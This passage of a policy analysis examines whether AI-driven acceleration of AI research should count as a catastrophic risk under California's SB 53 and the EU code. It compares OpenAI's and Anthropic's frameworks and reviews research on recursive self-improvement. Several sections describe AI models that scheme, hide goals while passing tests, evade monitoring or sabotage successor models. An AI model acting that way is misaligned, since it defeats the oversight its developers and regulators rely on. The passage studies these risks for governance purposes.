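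OpenAI's compliance framework instead uses the four categories that the code requires every signatory to assess. Self-improvement isn't one of them, and OpenAI mentions it only under loss of control, as a possible source of that risk. The EU's drafters had similarly moved automated AI research from its own entry to a possible cause of another risk.

OpenAI then sorts models into three tiers for loss of control:

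- A Tier 1 model reliably completes complex tasks, but not at the level of an expert, and deceives people only in narrow situations where someone has heavily prompted it to.
- A Tier 2 model has roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks, and can reliably evade detection.
- A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and hides its behaviour so well that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control.

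None of these tiers is defined by the pace of research. Suppose the model in the no-harm case is as good as an expert researcher but very bad at deception. It matches half of the description of Tier 2. If Tier 2 requires both halves, the model stays in Tier 1 however much it speeds up the company's research. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement", which suggests that it considers its thinking on self-improvement more settled. But it doesn't explain that thinking in the tiers, whose examples concern software projects and gaps in monitoring.

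OpenAI's wording is also narrower than the code's in one respect. The code lists a model creating other models as a cause of loss of control, while OpenAI refers to "autonomous self-improvement", which arguably doesn't cover building a separate successor. This looks more like loose drafting than a deliberate legal choice, because OpenAI's sentence already lists "self-improvement" two items earlier.

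The framework's treatment of internal models is harder to attribute to loose drafting. OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has deployed externally. It applies the process to internal models only "in some cases", and only for risks from circumventing oversight. SB 53 lists circumventing oversight as just one example of the risks from internal use, so in effect treating it as the only one is difficult to reconcile with the statute. If the company in the no-harm case copied this approach, it would have nothing to assess as long as its research model did not circumvent oversight, and it would never consider what that model might help to build.

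Elsewhere the framework is broader than SB 53. OpenAI defines the risks it covers as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, gives mass deaths or billion-dollar losses from a single incident as only one example, and omits the statute's list of conduct. Read literally, this definition would cover a disaster however it came about. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI needed one definition for two legal regimes, and only California's includes the list.

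### Anthropic's two frameworks

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says the plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. Its description does not mention automated AI research. A test of research ability could still fall under AI sabotage, since a model that does much of a company's research has many chances to sabotage it.

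Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, covers automated research in one of its four thresholds, "Automated R&D in key domains". Two others concern chemical and biological weapons, and the remaining one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, meaning systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out serious sabotage.

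Anthropic appears to have built its compliance framework around the law. Its voluntary policy has thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research. The compliance framework, as Anthropic describes it, covers the first two but not automated research. It also covers cyber offence, which is in both SB 53 and the code but has no threshold in the voluntary policy.

A footnote explains that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" "in its plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition", and Anthropic addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. Citing the policy as an admission that acceleration is a catastrophic risk under California law would therefore be a weak argument. The same footnote appeared in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, so Anthropic had made the distinction long before it decided that the pace of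 its own research had doubled.

Anthropic gives two reasons in its policy for worrying about automated research. The first is that fast progress in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power. The concern about the balance of power resembles the European code's "concentration of power", which SB 53 leaves out. The second reason is that faster AI research could make the policy's other threats "develop very quickly". Here Anthropic treats acceleration as a source of risk, as the European code does.

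| Document | Does it have a category for AI research? | What does the company measure? | What harm does it name? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Yes, "AI Self-improvement" | Ability to accelerate AI research | New challenges for human control | Voluntary |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | No; self-improvement is a possible cause of loss of control | Autonomy, level of expertise and ability to deceive | People unable to direct, modify or shut down a model | Written for SB 53 and the EU code |
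| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Yes, "Automated R&D in key domains" | Replacement of all its researchers, or a doubled pace of progress | Threats to international security; a disrupted balance of power; other threats arriving sooner | Voluntary |
| Anthropic: Frontier Compliance Framework | None in Anthropic's description | Capability tiers for each listed risk | Weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control | Written for SB 53 and other regulation |

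Google DeepMind has a comparable category. Future AGI lists machine-learning research and development among Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels", the points at which the company plans safeguards. Pistillo quotes a threshold, apparently Google DeepMind's, that depends on whether AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Like Anthropic's threshold, it measures pace, but it doesn't specify a number. Pistillo also cites the definition of internal deployment in the second version of Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, published in 2026. The definition covers models available only to Meta's staff, so Meta has considered models like the one in the no-harm case, but it doesn't set a threshold for their effect on research. Meta declined to sign the European code, so it has no framework under the code that could include such a threshold.

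### How Anthropic's test of pace works

Anthropic first adopted a threshold for AI research capabilities in October 2024 because they could bring rapid, unpredictable advances and outpace its ability to evaluate and address the risks. The first draft of the European code, released a month later, mentioned the speed of such advances but not what they might outpace.

The February 2026 version set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

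Under the July version, a company could meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is to have models that could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and it has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
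- The new rate is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has observed without such contributions, over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to causes such as more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate of AI progress takes more than doubling the annual gain, because gains multiply from year to year. In an example from Anthropic, developers use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two years of this would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a developer that doubles the rate must achieve that in one year. An 18-fold gain, twice the usual one, would raise the rate to only about 1.3 times the old one.

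The example also shows why more productive researchers may not be enough to double the overall pace of progress. If AI speeds up only the improvement of methods, and computing power still grows threefold a year, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold in a year to reach the required 81-fold gain (3 × 27 = 81). A 27-fold improvement took three years at the old rate, so AI would have to triple the pace at which methods improve.

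Anthropic added the comparison with its own past record to address a case that earlier versions left unclear. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI made up the difference, progress would be twice as fast as without AI but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the drag from other causes might continue to offset AI's contribution. A company could therefore depend on AI for much of its research and remain below the threshold. Anthropic is trying to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and admits that this has been difficult to turn into a test.

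The developer in the no-harm case would probably satisfy most of the conditions. AI causes the whole doubling, and if the earlier pace was the fastest the company had sustained by itself, the increase is a doubling against both baselines. The last condition is uncertain, because Anthropic might decide that no further acceleration was likely if research doubled in speed once and then settled at the new pace. Unlike SB 53's definition, the test does not depend on what harm might follow.

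Harm matters more in Anthropic's plans for after it meets the threshold. It intends to keep logs of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for problems, and do ambitious security research. It also recommends that developers in general make a strong argument that not even a government or the company's own chief executive could steal or misuse their models to cause a catastrophe. These measures deal with theft, misuse and misaligned models rather than the speed of research. Anthropic does promise to delay development in limited circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over every competitor and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

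### Results under the thresholds

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not meet an earlier threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. But it said ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with the one about compressing two years into one.

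A critic could say that Anthropic changed the threshold just as its models approached it. But version 2.1 had already included a separate, higher threshold for dramatic acceleration in March 2025, and Anthropic had promised to publish sabotage risk reports for its more capable models whether or not they met the lower threshold. Still, a company can change a voluntary threshold whenever it likes, so repeated findings that models fall below it are less informative than they look.

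In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not meet the automated research threshold. The model's research abilities were comparable to those of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, and it was not close to substituting for the company's scientists and engineers.

The February wording was about what "a model could" do, so it would have been hard to understand how Anthropic could meet the threshold in November when its newest released model did not. The July wording is about the pace of progress, including both progress Anthropic has observed and progress it expects.

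The policy requires Anthropic to obtain a full external review when a risk report omits important information and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the automated research threshold. If the company's pace meets the threshold but no released model does, it is unclear which model, if any, is highly capable.

METR's findings support Anthropic's determination more strongly on AI's share of the acceleration than on its overall size. Under the policy, AI need only plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But METR's best estimate of the overall speed-up was right at the threshold, and its range extended well below. Anthropic's judgement therefore depends heavily on what the company expects to happen next.

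OpenAI's claim is much vaguer. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a proposal for federal legislation in which the company reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems, which it explained as AI accelerating AI development. Under that explanation, the no-harm case counts as recursive self-improvement. OpenAI did not quantify these signs or present them as a finding under its Preparedness Framework, so they cannot be compared with Anthropic's determination. In a later discussion of policy, OpenAI used "fully autonomous recursive self-improvement" to describe something much more advanced, in which AI systems independently drive successive generations.

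The harms that OpenAI described to legislators are also different from the one in its compliance framework. It expected recursive self-improvement to increase competitive pressure among companies and countries and to create problems that existing institutions are not equipped to address, all of which could happen without anyone losing control of a model.

### Why a company might include or omit a threshold

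A company may set a threshold for AI research only as a precaution. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. A company can be similarly cautious when choosing categories, and track a capability because it might become dangerous without believing that any law requires this.

Companies also have legal reasons to leave a threshold out of a compliance document. SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the act. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic revised its test of pace in April and July 2026. Had the test been in its SB 53 framework, the company might have been legally required to publish a justification each time, and breaking a promise attached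 to the threshold could have broken the law. A cautious lawyer might advise keeping such a test in a voluntary policy even if she thought SB 53's definition covered acceleration.

OpenAI's omission is even weaker evidence of how it understands European law, because it published only a summary of its framework under the code. The full version could discuss research capabilities at length. It would be surprising if it did not discuss them at all, since the code lists them as a source of systemic risk.

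Both companies also wrote their compliance documents before METR's report provided the strongest evidence of acceleration. Anthropic published its framework almost eleven months before the report and OpenAI published its own more than five months before, so neither company could have written its list of risks in response to the doubling that METR measured.

Anthropic's view of what a law should contain seems to have changed in that period. In December 2025, the company described an earlier proposal for federal rules covering serious risks, including weapons and misaligned autonomous models, but did not mention automated research. In June 2026, it proposed a broader framework with four categories of catastrophic risk, one of which was AI that automates its own research and development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.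 Including a risk on this list doesn't imply that Anthropic thought existing law omitted it, since the list also includes biological weapons, which SB 53 plainly covers.

Company policies could influence the law more directly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for SB 53 and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to incorporating "industry-consensus best practices", so if every leading developer had a threshold for AI research, a regulator could argue that omitting one departed from the consensus. However, the framework only has to address catastrophic risks, and a company could answer that a threshold for AI research concerns something else. Developers also agree on little about what the threshold should be. Anthropic's is a doubling in the pace of progress or the replacement of its whole research staff, while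 other developers use looser terms such as "accelerate" and "substantially".

### The position of regulators

SB 53 does not require any state agency to approve a company's framework, so if California does not object to a framework, that does not mean it endorses the company's list of risks. The official statements described earlier, from California on the Hugging Face breach and from the EU's AI Office on marginal-risk clauses, did not endorse or dispute any company's classification of research acceleration.

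A national security memorandum by President Biden predates both the European code and SB 53. According to Pistillo, it directed the Department of Commerce to concentrate on testing for several capabilities, including the ability to automate the development of other models with the same capabilities. The memorandum, like the European code, treats automated AI research as something to test for, but it does not affect how SB 53 defines catastrophic risk.

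If California officials disagreed with a company's classification, the public might not find out. Developers submit their summaries of risk from internal use confidentially. The state must limit access to staff who need to see the summaries, which are exempt from its public records law.

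## Whether acceleration without direct harm should count as a risk in law

Legislatures could settle much of the uncertainty by including acceleration in the definitions. The best arguments for this concern lost time and hidden progress. They support requiring companies to report acceleration, or to reassess other risks because of it, more than they support calling it a risk in its own right. Even some of the writers most worried about automated AI research treat it as something that makes other dangers worse.

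### The case for naming acceleration

The most common argument for counting acceleration as a risk is that it would give governments less time to prepare. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that for the past decade outsiders have been able to watch AI progress and extrapolate from it, which gave governments some chance to prepare. They expect automated research to make this harder, because new capabilities would arrive sooner and might stay inside the company that built them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that if catastrophic capabilities improve faster, governments may fail to recognise emerging threats.

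Stix and colleagues expect a developer to replace its research model as soon as it has a better one, which may also leave the developer too little time to check each model before it starts work on the next. If a proper check takes six weeks and a better model arrives every four, the developer is always relying on a model it hasn't finished checking.

They illustrate "runaway AI progress" with a company whose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and nine times as efficient once AI does the research. This doubles the rate of progress, the same pace as in the no-harm case, because a ninefold gain equals two years of threefold gains. They mistakenly call it a tripling.

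Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, sets the danger level higher, at AI that could triple the pace of software progress. A company that used to take twelve months to halve the computing power needed to train a given model would then take four. Davidson counts this ability "among the most dangerous capabilities an AI can possess". He wants companies to pause once the pace has doubled, unless they already have strong safeguards, including security that could keep out a government's hackers.

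Davidson argues partly that speed breaks the procedures meant to catch other dangers. Test results go out of date sooner, outside reviewers can't keep up, and employees may not have time to raise the alarm. Speed could also remove two restraints on competition. At present, developers have to wait for new chips or investment, and each can roughly see how much computing power its rivals have. If software alone could produce very rapid progress, a company could no longer rule out that a competitor was pulling far ahead, and might become less careful. Davidson presents this as a rough note, and says that very rapid progress without more computing power "may well never happen".

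Another argument is that a small group could use AI to seize power without anyone losing control of a model. Stix and colleagues describe an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's best system and gradually start using it for their own ends. Traditional coups need many conspirators, any of whom might refuse to take part or reveal the plan, but AI systems could do most of this group's work. Until the group acts, its company could look exactly like the developer in the no-harm case.

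Finally, a definition built around incidents may lead developers and regulators to recognize the problem late. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing starts. AI used only inside a company produces no customer complaints or independent research that might alert a regulator. Under SB 53, a developer has nothing to assess until it connects its research to a particular kind of disaster, and it may be unable to do so until the dangerous model is nearly finished and most of the time for preparation has gone.

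### The case against naming it

The simplest objection is that acceleration is not itself a harm. Hugging Face said much the same about the entry on AI research in the first draft of the EU code. When people explain what is wrong with acceleration, they always cite something else, such as cyberattacks, unemployment or a coup, which a legislature could name directly.

Stix and colleagues don't really dispute this. They call automated research a "risk catalyst" and say that it "accelerates everything—upsides and downsides". They treat loss of control and the accumulation of power as the threats, and automated research as one cause of those threats. Their report is a good argument for addressing acceleration in law, but not for listing it beside weapons and cyberattacks.

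A second objection is that acceleration also brings benefits sooner. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by the research centre GovAI of a paper discussed below, says that very fast progress could make AI's benefits arrive much earlier. If the developer's next model helps to find a treatment for a fatal disease, getting it a year early saves people who would have died of the disease in that year. A definition that counts only the dangers of early arrival ignores the harm caused by delay.

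Faster research can also mean faster safety research. OpenAI once planned to automate research into keeping AI under control, and Davidson suggests that companies use more than twice as much computing power to run AI on that problem as on improving capabilities. He is less sure about this proposal than about any of his others, partly because it might be hard to tell the two kinds of research apart. If companies can't distinguish them, a regulator probably can't either, and a rule that discouraged acceleration would slow both.

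Vague legal terms are another worry. *More on SB 53*, a commentary published while the bill was before the Legislature, says that the risks are small and that the bill's costs outweigh its benefits for companies of every size. It objects that an employee facing dismissal could use loose phrases such as "loss of control" to get a court order protecting her job with hardly any evidence. The commentary doesn't discuss acceleration, but its argument would apply even more strongly to it, since nearly every researcher at a leading AI company could truthfully report that work had sped up.

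Critics who wanted a stronger law don't mention acceleration either. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law because it has no system for verifying companies' claims, no minimum standard for their safeguards and no emergency powers. Both critiques are about other problems, so neither is evidence about whether the law should name acceleration.

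The absence of direct harm doesn't by itself rule out treating acceleration as a risk in law. Speeding is illegal even on an empty road. But legislatures set speed limits using extensive evidence about how speed affects the number and severity of crashes. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI research, so a legislature can't say how much danger doubling the pace of research would add. The argument for acting without that evidence is strongest if acceleration compounds, because then there may be no time to collect it.

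### Whether acceleration compounds

If research doubles in speed once, everyone has half as long to prepare for each new model, but if the acceleration compounds, that time keeps shrinking with every generation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to work out which is happening. They ask under what conditions progress would keep speeding up without additional staff or computing power, which they call a "self-sustaining acceleration".

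The main loop in their model is simple. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms. Whether the loop feeds itself depends on three quantities multiplied together:

*return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1*

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. They estimate the return to research by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they estimate a return of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and find that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points.

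For progress to sustain itself, each additional point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. At that rate, a seven-point gain would almost triple effort, which is about enough to triple efficiency again the next year without more staff or chips.

The best available figure is lower. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, over a period in which its models gained about 16 points. This is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Redwood Research estimates that the same reported gain amounts to an effective labour speed-up of 1.55 times, which would lower the figure to about 3% per point. On these numbers, acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. But the 9% is an average over a period in which models became much more useful for research, so the return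 on the latest models could well be higher.

A more alarming paper, published in the same month, is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They note that AI systems that do research, unlike human researchers, can be copied. According to 董's *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report on the paper, a leading company might be able to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers on the computers it already has. The report gives the paper's estimate of the return to research as between about 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research and those returns held, progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months.

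These papers contradict each other less than they seem to. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop sustains itself now, when AI does part of the research, while Chan and colleagues describe what might happen once AI does all of it. They do seem to disagree about the return to research. If both groups are measuring the same quantity, putting 1.9 into the first paper's formula lowers the required gain from 15% a point to about 8%, slightly below the 9% that staff reports imply. With 1.2, the requirement is about 13%. Whether AI progress already sustains itself could therefore depend on the return to research, which outsiders can't estimate well.

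Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%. Making it infinitely efficient cuts the total by only 50%, because the other process needs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They also point out that companies may need more computing power to test new ideas, and that some algorithmic improvements help only in larger models. Chan and colleagues accept that hardware limits, diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating everything could prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report. In August, Axios' *AI's architects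 say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that people still chose research goals and validated results, so full automation had not yet arrived.

Acceleration might also be narrow, with AI improving very quickly at tasks that are easy to check, such as mathematics and software, but slowly at messier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. Narrow acceleration would make sudden mass unemployment less likely, but AI could still improve quickly at cyberattacks, since a hacker can usually tell whether an attack worked.

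A slower economic loop could also accelerate AI progress. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to build still more capable models. This loop could keep progress accelerating even if AI turned out to be mediocre at research. A law that named only automated research would not cover this loop, although both shorten the time available to prepare.

Forecasts don't resolve the disagreement. In *Import AI 455* (2026), Clark gave at least a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human involvement would exist by the end of 2028. In an August 2025 study, METR asked forecasters a different question, whether the pace of growth in effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) would triple by 2029. Experts gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%.

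METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace is good evidence of acceleration but weak evidence of compounding, because a one-time jump would produce the same result. Only a series of measurements could distinguish the two. A legislature doesn't have to wait for those measurements before asking for information, because even a single doubling halves the time to prepare. But the case for limiting how fast companies may go depends much more on whether progress is compounding.

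### Whether outsiders can measure it

Nobody can measure the pace of a company's research well from public information alone. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI developers spend on running models for their own research. OpenAI did say in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Without knowing the starting share, readers can't tell whether it rose from, say, 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

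Watching data centres may not reveal an acceleration, because software improvements could produce very rapid progress without the large hardware purchases that outsiders have relied on as a signal, as Stix and colleagues argue. Someone has to look inside the company. METR did so, and could say only that progress was between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as before.

Chan and colleagues want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and make those companies report four indicators. If AI research accelerated without causing direct harm, the results would be mixed.

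| Indicator | Likely result in the no-harm case | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research that is automated | Moderate, since people direct the work | The company may decide what counts as automated |
| Pace of progress | Doubled | Benchmarks may miss important abilities, or become too easy to show further gains |
| Division of research spending | More on running AI, relative to salaries | Falling prices may hide a large increase in use |
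| Use of AI in high-stakes research decisions | Low, since people approve the training runs | Staff may approve whatever the model recommends |

No single indicator is enough, because a company could automate most of its research without going any faster, or double its pace while people made every important decision. The first company would have more reason to worry about sabotage, and the second about whether its tests were keeping up.

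Measurement also involves a choice between accuracy and early notice. The main warning sign in the Forethought note is three years' worth of software progress within 18 months, which is long enough to make a lucky streak unlikely. But Chan and colleagues think a tenfold acceleration could also take about 18 months. Davidson would accept a shorter period, a year's progress in six months, if AI was very likely the cause. To catch sudden jumps, he would also test whether new models could do AI research tasks alone.

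This uncertainty is a serious problem for a law that bans or penalises a particular pace, because with a range as wide as METR's, a company could plausibly claim to be on either side of a twofold limit. The uncertainty matters less if the law requires companies to report their estimate and its range.

### Whether loss of control gives enough notice

A legislature might prefer to leave acceleration out and rely on loss of control, which is easier to recognise as a harm. A definition like the EU code's needn't take effect too late, since it requires companies to analyse in advance how control could be lost. This could work well for a research model that might sabotage its successor, provided the company knows what to look for.

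A model may be hiding the evidence that it is dangerous. Stix and colleagues are particularly worried about "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A system that schemes well will pass its tests. The pace of research is easier to observe, because it shows in the company's results even if the model is deceptive. If the pace doubles, the company has half as long to find out whether a model is scheming before that model helps to build the next one, though the faster pace doesn't itself show that the model is scheming.

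A definition based on loss of control also leaves out the concern about power. A small group that wanted to use AI against an elected government would want models that obeyed it perfectly, and the definition would apply less as the group's control improved.

SB 53's definition would give less notice than the EU's, because it covers a model evading control only in an incident that causes mass casualties or enormous losses. Its reporting timetable is also too slow for rapid acceleration. At ten times the normal pace, two and a half years' worth of progress would happen between quarterly summaries, so a company could follow the timetable exactly while the state remained several generations of models behind. Adding acceleration to the definition wouldn't fix this unless reports also became more frequent as progress sped up.

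### A named risk

The most direct way to write acceleration into law is to list it as a risk, as the EU code's first draft did. Every company covered would then have to analyse it, even if the company said it did not see how acceleration could lead to a disaster. But the draft did not specify what harm acceleration might cause.

A legislature could fix this by describing the consequence it fears, for example "acceleration that leaves developers or public authorities without adequate time to test new models or prepare for them". A company would then at least know that it had to assess whether its own testing was keeping up and how long others need to prepare. The second is hard for a company to judge, because it depends on how quickly hospitals or power companies could improve their defences. The word "adequate" would also lead to a lot of litigation.

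### A trigger for testing or assessment

The law could instead treat a model's research ability as a reason to look for other risks. The tests that President Biden ordered in his October 2024 national security memorandum took this approach. Pistillo quotes the wording, which covers models that can "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". "Such capabilities" appears to refer to the other dangerous abilities on the memorandum's list. If so, the test covers models that can build dangerous models, whether or not they speed up research.

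Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* says that the memorandum and the EU AI Act both highlight AI that builds better AI as a key concern. This somewhat overstates its place in both texts, which mention it as one item among several. Still, the memorandum's wording has an advantage over a named risk, because it ties the test to a recognisable danger but applies it one step earlier, to the model that could create that danger. In the no-harm case, the government would ask whether the research model could produce, say, a successor that was expert at hacking, and wouldn't need to measure the company's pace. As in the EU code, though, the word "automate" might not cover a model that only assists people. The instruction also applied to a government department and imposed no duty on developers.

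Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on 29 September 2025. According to Kwon and Casper, it calls for evaluations of scheming, loss of control and the potential for AI to "exceed human oversight or operational control". These are possible results of automated research, but the list doesn't include a faster pace of research, so the trigger could miss acceleration that causes no direct harm. Under the bill, the government could demand a company's code, data and model weights, far more than California can get under SB 53.

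But Kwon and Casper found that the bill's enforcement provisions apply only when a company releases a system externally. The developer in the no-harm case never releases its research model, so it would face no enforcement however capable the model became. The government would also have to know which companies to ask. Adding "automated AI research" to the list of things to evaluate would not address either problem, so the bill would first have to cover internal use.

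### A reporting duty without a finding of risk

The law could also require companies to report acceleration whether or not anyone considers it a risk. Chan and colleagues' four indicators would work this way, as would the recommendation by Newsom's panel that developers disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes a broader set of 23 proposals from the think tank IFP for addressing the risks of automating AI research. Clark calls them "low-regret", meaning they would be worth adopting even if the worst fears proved wrong.

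This approach deals with most of the objections. The government doesn't have to claim that speed is an injury, the company can go on producing whatever benefits faster research brings, and even an uncertain estimate is useful. The main drawback is that it weakens commercial secrecy, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence. Confidential reports would reduce this problem but do less to reassure competitors, and Davidson thinks visible outside oversight could discourage companies from racing.

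A reporting duty is also weak if nobody can act on the reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes SB 53 for not requiring companies to reduce even substantial catastrophic risks that they have identified themselves. Chan and colleagues want governments to have stronger tools, including safety requirements, limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and the power to halt high-stakes experiments. Because these tools would restrict what companies can do, they need a better justification than a duty to report numbers does, and the objections about benefits and measurement apply to them fully.

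Speed limits would be particularly hard to write into law. In Davidson's version, a company works out how fast it can safely improve its models and promises not to go faster, unless keeping the promise would put it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. That exception may be sensible in a voluntary policy, but in a statute it would give every company a reason to argue that its competitors were less cautious, and a court would have to compare the safety practices of several secretive companies.

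Any list of indicators will also go out of date as benchmarks become too easy and companies reorganise their research. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that Congress takes too long to amend federal laws, and wants an agency to be able to change which incidents companies must report and what their safety frameworks must contain. This is also a reason for the statute to require companies to report acceleration but let an agency choose the indicators.

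If such a report showed that a company's pace had doubled, a legislature could require the company to redo its assessments of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, using the earlier dates at which it now expected more capable models. The company could use the whole range of its estimate, so a dispute about whether the true figure was 1.8 or 2.2 would matter less. The developer in the no-harm case would have to report its figures and repeat the assessments, but it wouldn't have to slow down unless the assessments found a danger it couldn't control.
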